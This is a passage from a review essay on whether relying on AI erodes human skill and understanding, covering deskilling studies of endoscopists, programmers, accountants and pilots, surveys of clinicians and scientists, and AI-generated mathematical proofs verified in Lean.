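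The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one, because both are compatible with a moderate loss. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the lower end of the interval was an odds ratio of 0.76, which would reduce their detection from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large a loss as in Poland. The Polish interval ran from 0.53 to 0.89. The Norwegian result is also compatible with no loss or a small gain.

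The studies also differed in what they measured and in their patients. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, the detector helped mainly in finding adenomas smaller than a centimetre, including many of 5 millimetres or less. A doctor who depends on a detector might therefore start to miss the smallest growths when it is off. The Polish measure would reflect this, but the Norwegian one excludes polyps that look smaller than 5 millimetres. About 13 per cent of the Norwegian patients were having a colonoscopy because of inflammatory bowel disease, while the Polish study left out anyone with that condition.

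The schedules may matter most. The Polish doctors switched between days with and without AI, so they could have got used to waiting for the detector to mark a polyp and kept doing so when it was off. The Norwegian doctors stopped using it altogether, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the detector has gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have come to depend on the detector, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. Some doctors found its sound signal disturbing.

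Leaving the detector on all the time may not solve the problem, because the Polish doctors did no better with AI than before it arrived, and a cyberattack or breakdown could still leave doctors to work without it. To find out whether the loss is real, Budzyń and colleagues want randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work for a time with AI and for a time without it. If chance decided which doctors started with AI, a change in patients or workload at a centre would affect both groups alike.

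### Doctors who learn with a detector

Trainees who rely on a detector to find polyps may never acquire the skill that experienced endoscopists could lose. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found no sign of this among six young doctors at one Polish centre. Three had trained with a detector and three without, and all had to complete at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers examined the records of each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies after training, all performed without AI.

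The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients and sessile lesions in 12.5 per cent, compared with 30.3 and 7.1 per cent for those who had trained without it. Orzeszko and colleagues think that the detector's frequent alerts, including the false ones, taught the trainees to examine the bowel thoroughly. The AI-trained doctors took a median of 9 minutes to withdraw the scope, compared with 8 for the others, but this time was not recorded for 38 per cent of patients.

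These results are less certain than they look, because the study included 6,000 patients but compares only three doctors with three others. Doctors' detection rates vary so much that a gap of five points could easily come from who happened to be in each group. The doctors weren't randomly assigned to train with AI, and they may have had different mentors. The study shows that trainees can learn with a detector and still do well without it, but it doesn't show that the detector made them better.

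The inexperienced Norwegian doctors did not keep their gain, perhaps because they used the detector for only about 100 colonoscopies each and had already finished their basic training. In one of the letters about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that trainees will learn to look for the detector's marks instead of for polyps. They recommend regular sessions with the AI off, which would also let supervisors see what each trainee can find alone.

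### Programmers' practice records

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 programmers from 2018 to 2025, using records from Codeforces, a website where people practise programming and enter contests. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for the pattern that AI help would probably leave: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem and fewer quick retries to fix errors. He also identified users who had reached two major international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person.

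After ChatGPT's release, users outside those contests who showed the pattern more strongly improved more slowly. Each standard deviation increase in the pattern was associated with a gain about 18 rating points smaller, or roughly 6 per cent of the average gain. There was no clear relation among users who had reached the contests. Among recent entrants to one of the contests, a larger shift towards the pattern was associated with higher team scores, though this result was borderline (p = 0.055).

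Yao thinks that some users let AI do their practice for them while others use it to practise better, and that qualifying rounds without AI select the second kind. This fits the randomised trials, in which the effect of practising with AI depended on how people used it. But good programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt, and the shift towards the pattern didn't clearly begin with the release of ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, an earlier coding assistant. The records can't show whether AI caused any of these differences.

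### Accountants and pilots

Older kinds of automation have been used long enough to show what can happen over a decade or more. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied accountants whose company stopped using a program that had automated part of their work. According to *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), the accountants had used the program, which didn't involve AI, for more than ten years. When it was gone, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

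*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* calls this loss of skill *latent deskilling* because it may not be obvious while the program is running. Neither the staff nor the company needs the skill then, so nobody has a reason to test it.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how such a loss can develop. As people rely more on automation, they become complacent. They pay less attention to what the system is doing, do less to maintain their own competence and check its output less carefully. Their skills then erode, and they and their managers may not notice. These are case studies, so they can't show how often this happens. The 2018 study also relied on what came to light after the program was gone, rather than on tests of the accountants before and after they used it.

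Pilots have worked with automation even longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flying, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

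This suggests that people can keep a practised physical skill while losing the ability to follow what is going on. But the study tested the pilots only once, so it can't show how well they did these tasks earlier in their careers. Other research has found losses in manual flying too, and Budzyń and colleagues cite it as a parallel to their own results.

### Attention, habit and understanding

A detection rate is a poor measure of what a doctor understands. She may miss a polyp because she never brings that part of the bowel into view, doesn't notice the polyp on the screen, or mistakes it for normal tissue. All three kinds of miss lower her rate equally, but only the last suggests that she lacks knowledge about polyps. She could also miss more polyps because she is withdrawing the camera faster.

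Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without AI. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less over the colonoscopy image when a detector was on. Osmani doubts that doctors with more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and asks whether they had only changed their habits. The doctors seem unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma is or why it matters.

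Van de Sande and colleagues offer a more favourable explanation, which they call *skill reallocation*. A doctor who trusts the detector to spot polyps may spend less effort on watching every frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel, or on deciding which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend separate audits of doctors' performance with and without AI. The Polish study didn't measure whether the doctors had become better at anything else.

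Researchers could use Ginac's check to tell a lapse of attention from a loss of skill. They would show doctors colonoscopy recordings without AI marks, once before the doctors start using an AI detector and again some months later. At each missed polyp, they would stop the recording and ask the doctor to look again. A doctor who had once recognised such polyps but now saw only normal tissue, even on a second look, would have lost some of her skill. On Stuart's account, this would in itself be a loss of understanding, but on Hills's it need not be.

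The accountants probably lost something closer to understanding, because people who no longer know how to do a task often struggle to explain it or to notice when the program has done it wrong. Penttinen argues in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that companies have to let go of obsolete skills to benefit from automation, and that the harm comes when people remain accountable for tasks they don't understand well enough. An endoscopist who has stopped looking carefully may need only regular days without the detector, but an accountant who has forgotten how to do a calculation has to relearn it, and colleagues who could have taught it may have forgotten it too.

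## What practitioners report in surveys and interviews

Surveys and interviews can reveal people's reasons, their shortcuts, the time pressure they work under and who they expect to be blamed for a mistake. For example, an endoscopist who finds fewer polyps than she used to might say, if asked, that she stopped searching the edges of the screen because her detector usually spots polyps there before she does. Surveys and interviews are weaker evidence of how well people understand their results, because people tend to overrate their own understanding.

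### Five relationships with AI

*Towards a typology of epistemic relationships in human–AI interaction* (Yang and Ma, 2026) analysed interviews with 31 academics from various disciplines and regions about using AI in research and teaching. Yang and Ma looked at how the academics assessed the AI's output, what kind of trust they had in it and how they saw their own role in producing knowledge, and found five types of relationship. The table illustrates each type with an invented example of an economist studying whether a new railway line raised rents.

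| Relationship | What the economist might do |
|---|---|
| Instrumental reliance | Has the AI tidy the wording of an argument she worked out alone |
| Contingent delegation | Lets the AI clean her data, but checks the result closely if much depends on it |
| Co-agency collaboration | Develops her argument in a long exchange, building on some of the AI's suggestions and rejecting others |
| Authority displacement | Accepts the AI's verdict on the railway in place of her own or a colleague's |
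| Epistemic abstention | Keeps AI out of any work that produces knowledge |

Authority displacement poses the clearest risk to understanding, since an economist who has only accepted the AI's conclusion may be unable to defend it. But the type of relationship doesn't determine how much she understands. She could avoid AI and still run a standard analysis by rote, or argue with a chatbot for a week and then be able to justify every step. Yang and Ma also found that the relationships depend on the task, so the same person may have several. Thirty-one interviews can show a range of relationships, but not how common each one is.

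People may also misdescribe their relationship with AI. *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), a paper on knowledge work, uses "relational dissonance" to mean a gap between how people describe an AI system and how they deal with it. For example, someone who calls a chatbot "just a tool" in an interview may still rely on it to interpret her data.

Interviews explain better than surveys why people use AI or refuse to. *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026) reports interviews with people who judge whether results from animals are likely to hold in patients. One participant wouldn't let AI extract information from papers because it conflicted with his habit of reading them closely. Another had largely replaced manual searching with AI tools. A usage survey would count the first as a non-user, and readers might attribute that to poor training or distrust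 of technology, when he was protecting the close reading that helped him understand the evidence.

Participants in the same study had come across invented publications, wrong citations and inaccurate summaries, so they spent less effort on finding papers and more on checking what the AI gave them. Several found a summary hard to check when it had no links to the passages it was based on. One never relied on a single AI tool because they feared missing relevant studies. Using more than one tool may turn up more papers, but it doesn't help anyone understand them. Another participant said that AI made writing search queries much faster, but that reading the papers still took the most time.

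### How much scientists check

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day. The study reports that AI saved an average of just under seven hours a week. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) specifies that this average covers only scientists who reported a net saving.

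Mihai Codreanu told Hall (*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 2026) that 89 per cent of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its outputs, and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter. Hall adds that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have overrepresented frequent AI users.

The figures show that scientists, by their own account, don't simply accept what AI produces. But the time they spend checking is a poor measure of how well they understand the results, partly because checking means different things in different fields. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says that it means reviewing a proof or code in mathematics and computer science, and running laboratory tests in the life sciences. A mathematician who works through a proof may come to see why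 the theorem holds, while a biologist who reports the same number of hours testing a predicted protein function learns whether the prediction was right but may have no better idea why.

In *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) examined more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking the AI to clarify, check or revise its output. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request required more scientific expertise.

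The scientists may have checked some of the other two-thirds too, since opening a cited paper or rerunning an analysis leaves no trace in the chat. Some who asked for a revision may only have wanted a different style. Still, the records don't depend on anyone's memory, and they suggest that scientists take more care where a mistake would be harder to spot.

Many researchers admit that they don't know AI tools well, so not all of them are overconfident. Aiken and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 survey in which 58 per cent of researchers worldwide used AI in their work, up from 37 per cent a year earlier, but only 27 per cent thought they had adequate training in it. However, it is easier to admit to a lack of training than to notice that one can't explain a particular result.

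### Confidence and critical thinking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They described 936 examples of this use. For each one, they said whether they had thought critically and how confident they were that they could do the task themselves and that the AI could do it. They reported critical thinking in about six out of ten examples.

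Survey respondents who were more confident in the AI were less likely to report thinking critically, while those more confident in their own ability were more likely to. For every kind of thinking in the survey, from recalling facts to evaluating ideas, more respondents said AI had reduced the effort than said it had increased it. They also reported spending less time gathering information and more time verifying it and fitting the AI's answers to the task.

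Some participants said they didn't think critically because they considered the task too trivial, while others lacked time or didn't know how to improve the AI's answer. One participant in sales had a daily quota and little time to think about what the AI produced. A lower quota might help this person, but more training in how language models work wouldn't help much.

The survey does not establish that trusting AI makes people think less. People may trust it most on easy tasks, which need little thought, or those who dislike effortful thinking may be more willing both to trust the AI and to skip checking its work. The survey also relied on people to recognise critical thinking in themselves, and Lee and colleagues note that some participants seemed to confuse finding the AI easy to use with having to think less critically. Nobody scored the work, so people who reported a lot of critical thinking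 may still have accepted wrong answers.

### Radiologists whose tools disagreed with them

Researchers can rely less on people's memories by watching them work. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) watched radiologists at work in three departments of a large American hospital. One department used an AI tool to diagnose breast cancer, another to diagnose lung cancer, and the third to estimate how mature a child's bones were.

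In all three departments, the tools' results often disagreed with the radiologists' first judgment and came without explanation. This left the radiologists less certain, because they could not tell whether the tool had detected something they had missed or was wrong.

The lung radiologists regularly took the tool's results into account in their final decisions, using what Lebovitz and colleagues call *AI interrogation practices*. They worked out how its results related to their own knowledge. For instance, if a tool marks a spot that a radiologist has passed over, she can return to the scan, consider what might have triggered the mark and decide whether it changes her diagnosis. The radiologists in the other two departments didn't do this and generally left the tool's results out of their decisions.

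Those two departments would have had low over-reliance rates in an experiment. Researchers who watched them found that they ignored the tool because they couldn't make sense of the disagreement, so they would presumably have ignored its correct results too. The lung radiologists used their subject knowledge to make up for what they didn't know about the tool. That takes time, and a hospital that bought the tool to speed up its radiologists might discourage the habit that made it useful.

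It is less clear how much the lung radiologists understood about the tool. A radiologist can think of a plausible reason for a mark when the tool was responding to something else, and she won't find out from her daily work that she was wrong. The study also examined how radiologists reached their judgments, not whether the judgments were right, so it can't show that questioning the tool led to better diagnoses. It covered only one hospital, with tools older than the language models many doctors now use.

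### What doctors and nurses fear

In June 2026, Lenharo reported that 70 per cent of nurses and 77 per cent of physicians in an American survey worried about losing their skills by relying too much on AI. The figures match those in Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), for which the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses in March. The gap between the two professions could easily be due to chance, because the samples were small.

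According to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients*, the survey report defines deskilling as over-reliance on AI that reduces people's skills and their ability to spot inaccuracies. The report gives the question as "How concerned are you about deskilling?", which doesn't specify whose skills, so a doctor could say she was concerned while thinking of her colleagues, her students or the profession in general.

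A larger survey, the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), asked about these groups separately. The 1,163 physicians rated their concern about AI causing a loss of skills on a scale from 1 to 5. For their own skills, 28 per cent chose 4 or 5, compared with 40 per cent for their colleagues' skills and 70 per cent for those of medical students and residents. So the claim that 77 per cent of American physicians fear losing their own skills is probably an overstatement.

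Some of this difference may be vanity, but there is also a good reason for it, since a physician with 20 years' experience could lose skills that a resident may never acquire at all. Also, few of the physicians used AI for the tasks that most need judgment. In the same survey, 39 per cent used it to summarise research and standards of care, but only 17 per cent to assist with diagnosis.

The Wolters Kluwer survey also found that 73 per cent of clinicians were somewhat or very confident that they could tell whether an AI answer was clinically valid without consulting another source, and that 77 per cent said they verified AI outputs. The company has an interest in the finding about verification, because the report names its own product, UpToDate, among the trusted databases clinicians use for this. The clinicians' confidence is also hard to reconcile with the trial in Pakistan, where a language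 model's faulty suggestions misled doctors who had trained in using AI. Both results can be true if clinicians recognise most bad answers but miss the plausible ones, or if they check carefully only when something already looks wrong.

Clinicians are often unsure who is responsible when they miss an AI error. Only 27 per cent of those in the Wolters Kluwer survey knew of a published AI policy at their workplace, and 22 per cent of that group, or about 6 per cent of everyone surveyed, said it set out the separate responsibilities of clinicians and AI tools. When the American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven regulatory measures that would make them trust and adopt AI, clear rules on liability came first on average. A doctor who expects to be blamed for any error has a reason to check the AI's work, but she also has a reason to follow its advice if she thinks overruling it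 would be harder to defend in court.

### Fears and measured losses

The share of doctors who worry can't be compared directly with the share of polyps they miss, but the doctors who worry can be compared with those who seem to have lost skill. In the American Medical Association's survey, 35 per cent of physicians in their first ten years of practice were concerned about their own skills, compared with 21 per cent of those with more than 30 years. Yet the clearest evidence that doctors have lost skill, though uncertain, comes from the highly experienced endoscopists in Poland, so long experience is not an obvious reason to feel safe.

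Experiments give more support to the widespread concern about trainees, since programmers and school pupils often learned less when AI did their practice for them. There is little direct evidence about trainee doctors, and the small Polish study of endoscopists who had learned with a detector found no sign of harm.

Low concern would be more reassuring if people could tell when they were losing a skill. The accountants might have reported little concern if they had been surveyed a year before their company stopped using its software. A hospital could check whether its endoscopists are better judges of their own skill by asking each of them to predict her detection rate without AI, then turning the detector off long enough to measure it.

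## Results that outrun understanding in science and mathematics

In mathematics, computers have produced correct results that at first nobody could fully explain, whereas a doctor who can't explain a diagnosis can usually find a colleague who can.

An early example is the proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof in 1977 that relied on a computer to check more cases than any person could work through.

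Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need a fifth colour, and considered one with as few countries as possible. That map can't contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, someone could shrink that country to nothing, colour the smaller map with four colours, then put the country back and give it a colour that none of its neighbours has. Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand more complicated arrangements of countries. They showed that the map would have to contain at least one of them, then used a computer to show that it couldn't contain any, so no map needs a fifth colour.

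*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, by the computer scientist Hoda Heidari and the philosopher Aydin Mohseni of Carnegie Mellon University, discusses Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem. Mathematicians argued over whether the two had proved the theorem or merely shown that it was true. They came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand both that strategy and the program that checked the cases. Someone who has worked through the case of a country with three neighbours knows what kind of work the computer did on the others. But the proof gives no short reason why four colours are enough.

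### What a Lean check establishes

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated solutions to open problems in mathematics and computer science. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. One proof settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation is extremely hard. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for many years.

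She read OpenAI's paper that night and texted him that it felt "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". She found it impossible to read without AI help. The claims she needed about one central construction were scattered across the paper, so she had the AI model Astra put them together. The paper also drew on earlier work in a way that some results seemed to rule out, and it didn't discuss why this was possible. She suspected there might be another proof, based on a more natural construction.

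The paper came with a proof in Lean, a proof assistant. In Lean, a person or an AI system writes a proof as computer code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against the basic rules of logic. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that before relying on the result, people still have to check that the Lean code states the right theorem, that it compiles, that it proves that statement and not another, and that the kernel hasn't accepted an invalid proof.

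Buzzard illustrates the first check with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A short piece of Lean code can look like this theorem and still be false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean will notice this at once, but other statements are much harder to check. To state the classification of finite simple groups, an AI system used about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. OpenAI's release included 290 theorems with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

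The kernel can have bugs too, and some bugs have allowed proofs that 0 = 1, so people run important proofs through several checkers written by different programmers. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), the programmer Joachim Breitner describes creating a checker that comes with its own mathematical proof of soundness. Six weeks after the October release, Aaronson knew of no retracted AI result that had a Lean certificate, though several without one had been retracted.

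A careful Lean check is excellent evidence that a theorem is true. But it doesn't identify the few steps that contain the main idea, and Moshkovitz can't learn from it why the earlier work was usable after all. A mathematician who accepts a theorem because of a Lean check is in much the same position as the doctor who accepts a reliable system's diagnosis of a rash.

### A theorem that nobody can yet explain

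The Riemann hypothesis, first stated in 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. If each whole number x above 1 had an independent chance of 1/ln x of being prime, we would expect about 78,600 primes below a million. There are 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the difference between the expected and actual number of primes up to any number n is never much more than the square root of n, which is 1,000 for a million.

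On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, written in 17.4 million lines of Lean, that he had produced with the company's AI models. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several checkers, including Breitner's, had accepted the proof. The communities said they looked forward to work that would help explain the proof's new ideas.

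A few hours earlier, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had objected that no mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct and that nobody could reasonably claim to understand it. The certification addressed the first objection but not the second.

Alpöge did not release a version in ordinary mathematical language. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he first said that one would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and the real figure was 60,000. Reading it at 100 pages a day would take 600 days. Alpöge also wrote, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end", so a reader might spend many of those days on pages that a better proof would leave out.

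Aaronson expects explaining the proof to take years. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he writes that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain, distil and reconstruct the ideas for themselves. Landymore reports that another mathematician, who says he had worked on the problem for over a decade, rushed to release his own proof of less than 1,000 pages. If it is correct, mathematicians could learn from it why the Riemann hypothesis is true before they understand the AI's proof.

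The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that Alpöge's code is not a proof, because a proof has to be something people can share and follow, and it has to give them insight. Proofs by human mathematicians are often incomplete and contain small mistakes, so on their account a slightly faulty argument that people can follow may deserve to be called a proof more than flawless code that they can't. Their definition describes what mathematicians want from a proof, but the Riemann hypothesis is now known to be true even if the code doesn't meet that definition. The result is therefore better described as verified but not yet understood.

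Thomas Hales, who proved a famous conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, values consistency and reliability most in mathematics. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), he recalls that turning his proof into a formal one took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In both cases, mathematicians already had a proof that specialists could explain, and the computer made it more certain. With the Riemann hypothesis, the certainty came before the explanation. Certainty is enough for anyone who only wants to use the theorem, but a mathematician who hopes to apply the proof's method to another problem has to find out what the method is.

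### Proofs that specialists have worked through

In 2009, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if a low-degree polynomial turns a string of bits into a number between 0 and 1, and that number varies a fair amount from string to string, then at least one bit must have a noticeable influence on it. If this was true, they could show that quantum computers have no dramatic advantage on problems in which the computer answers a yes-or-no question about a long string of random bits and can look up only some of them.

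Their argument starts from the fact that the chance that a quantum algorithm answers yes is a polynomial of this kind, with degree at most twice the number of lookups the algorithm makes. An ordinary computer can look up the most influential bit, find which bit is now the most influential, and repeat. Once no influential bit is left, the polynomial is nearly constant, so the computer can work out what the quantum algorithm would have answered for most strings.

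In November 2026, a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced that it had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with an AI model. Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), "I haven't yet understood the proof, although I hope to". He believed it because it had a Lean certificate and specialists had already read and understood it. Four of them, from MIT and Stanford, had written an exposition for others.

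Aaronson could not explain why his conjecture was true, but he knew what followed from it. When another computer scientist announced online that the proof had ended hopes of quantum supremacy, Aaronson replied that it ruled out only one kind of quantum advantage, which he and Ambainis had never expected to exist. The theorem doesn't affect the best-known quantum algorithm, which factors large numbers, because that algorithm doesn't work with random bits. So Aaronson could answer questions about the theorem's consequences that most people couldn't, while the specialists could also answer questions about its proof.

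OpenAI's faster method for multiplying matrices gives more detailed evidence of what people can learn from an AI proof. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the ordinary way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications. Since 1969, researchers had gradually lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.3713. One of the October papers lowered it to 2.25.

The proof starts from the fact that polynomials can be multiplied using few multiplications of numbers. Expanding (p + qt)(r + st) term by term takes four multiplications. But the answer has only three coefficients, so its values at three points determine it. Multiplying the values of the two brackets at t = 0, 1 and −1 gives those three values with only three multiplications. In general, if one polynomial has a coefficients and the other has b, this method takes a + b − 1 multiplications instead of a × b. With 100 coefficients each, that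 is 199 instead of 10,000.

OpenAI's proof fits matrix multiplications inside polynomial ones. At one step, it uses a single multiplication by a long polynomial to do three shorter multiplications. Two are easy to see, because the first can use the long polynomial's lowest coefficients and the second its highest. The proof then adds a third, with the roles of its inputs and outputs rearranged.

Sixteen days after the release, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) explained all this in their own terms in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*. OpenAI had proved its result for complex numbers, and they extended it to every number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They also covered matrices that aren't square. Then they proved that combining the proof's ingredients under its own rules can't bring the exponent below 9/4.

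OpenAI's proof showed that a fast method exists without constructing one. Other researchers supplied an explicit algorithm in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026). It uses only whole-number arithmetic but would be far too slow in practice. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, found a simpler proof that avoids some of the abstract machinery. Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, identified the main technical advance in OpenAI's proof and traced its connections with earlier work.

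These papers show most of what Hills requires for understanding why a fact holds, since their authors explain the result in their own words and apply the reasoning to similar cases. They are also an example of what Krenn and colleagues meant by AI as a source of inspiration, because people turned a surprising output into ideas they could use elsewhere. The proof was well suited to this because it is only 13 pages long, according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a catalogue of new methods from OpenAI's release, and it used a mathematical framework from the 1980s that specialists already knew.

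On 24 November, OpenAI released a second proof, which showed that no method can bring the exponent below 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls colleagues who had been extremely confident that the true exponent was 2. He had never expected that proving any limit above 2 would be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. The earlier papers explain why 9/4 is possible, but the barrier that Amanov and colleagues found applies to only one set of ingredients, so specialists will have to work through the new proof to understand why no lower exponent is possible.

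### Understanding as something a community has

Heidari and Mohseni think science should aim for an understanding that a community of people shares and passes on. They assume that AI is more accurate and efficient than human researchers at the core tasks of science, and argue that people must still be able to explain the work (*comprehension*) and to challenge or reject its claims (*critical assessment*). The community must also keep the skills it needs to avoid depending wholly on a particular AI system (*capability retention*).

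No single scientist has to meet all these requirements for every result. A community understands the Aaronson-Ambainis proof if some members understand it and the others can question them. But the philosopher Kenneth Boyd has warned that the idea of group understanding becomes empty if no member has to grasp anything. Storing the proof where everyone can download it isn't enough either. Zhu and colleagues add that members have to be able to find and combine one another's expertise, examine disagreements, and keep doing so as people join and leave.

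The table applies the three requirements to the results above, as things stood in early December 2026.

| Result | Can people explain it? | Can they challenge it? | Can they carry on without the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | The strategy, but not every case | Yes, including the program | Yes, since people devised the method |
| Matrix multiplication with exponent 9/4 | Yes | Yes, and they know the method's limits | Probably |
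| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | Specialists can | Specialists can | Probably |
| Riemann hypothesis | Not yet | They can check the code, but not question the ideas | Not yet |

The last column is the least certain because a published exposition doesn't show how its authors wrote it. They may have used AI tools, as Moshkovitz did to read the Unique Games paper. Heidari and Mohseni would test capability in the examinations, job talks and replies to reviewers that universities already use to test it, because they care less about whether a researcher used AI than about whether she can answer for the work without it.

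Such tests also guard against the illusions of understanding that AI could give scientists, a danger Messeri and Crockett raised in a 2024 article in *Nature*. A mathematician might follow an AI proof line by line, agree with every step and feel that she understands the theorem, but be unable to say what would go wrong without one of its assumptions. Messeri and Crockett also warned of *methodological monocultures*, in which scientists come to rely on the same methods. If a hundred laboratories ask the same AI system which drugs to test and how, and it recommends a test that misses a certain side effect, all hundred will miss it, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

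### When to hand over a task

Heidari and Mohseni turn their account into a two-part test. Researchers should hand a task to AI only if their community will still be able to explain, defend and argue against the results on its own, and won't lose the skills this takes. Accountable people should also continue to judge which questions matter and what the findings mean.

How much AI use the test allows depends on which part of the work produces the understanding. In a systematic review of medical trials, understanding comes mainly from the synthesis, so AI can search for and screen the papers. An anthropologist who lives with the people she studies learns from her relationship with them, so an AI interviewer would change the research instead of speeding it up. When people already understand the work, AI can do most of the checking. New researchers should do the skill-building parts themselves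 until they are competent.

The test is harder to apply to an open problem in mathematics. Before an AI system finds a proof, nobody knows whether it will be 13 pages long or 60,000, so nobody can know whether the community will be able to understand it. Applied strictly, the test would have barred mathematicians from asking for either proof. Heidari and Mohseni present their recommendations as defaults, not prohibitions. They approve of releasing results openly with machine-checkable proofs but object to releasing them faster than the community can examine them, and OpenAI's October release did both.

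Heidari and Mohseni's labels "verified" and "understood" are more useful here because people can apply them after a result arrives. A paper reporting an AI result would state whether anyone can explain why it holds, and if nobody can, later papers that relied on it would say so too. For example, number theorists have proved many theorems by assuming that the Riemann hypothesis is true. If AI produced a proof of the hypothesis that nobody could yet explain, those theorems would depend on that proof instead of an assumption. Heidari and Mohseni want funders to pay for explaining such results, starting with those that many other results rely on or whose failure would do serious harm.

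A false label would be fairly easy to expose, because anyone can question researchers who claim to understand a result. Nobody can see, however, whether they thought of an interpretation before they consulted an AI. Two labels are also too few for a result such as the matrix multiplication exponent, where people may understand why 9/4 is possible long before they understand why it is the limit. Researchers could solve this by labelling each claim instead of the whole paper.

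### Lives lost to delay

An obvious objection is that insisting on understanding could delay cures. If AI working alone could find a cure years sooner than human researchers, people would die waiting for the slower research.

Heidari and Mohseni reply that their framework governs what scientists record as understood, not which treatments doctors may use. If clinical trials show that an AI-designed drug works, doctors can prescribe it at once, just as they used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding it. Scientists would label the finding verified and try to explain it later. Heidari and Mohseni add that people who use something they don't understand are less able to anticipate or correct its effects.

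An AI system might find a cure sooner if nobody had to follow its research. One proposal for such cases is an urgent-need track, which would suspend the requirement that people understand the research while it is under way. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives must agree through a democratic process, researchers must disclose the suspension, and the results must get priority when people later work to explain them. People would still decide what to research and what the findings mean.

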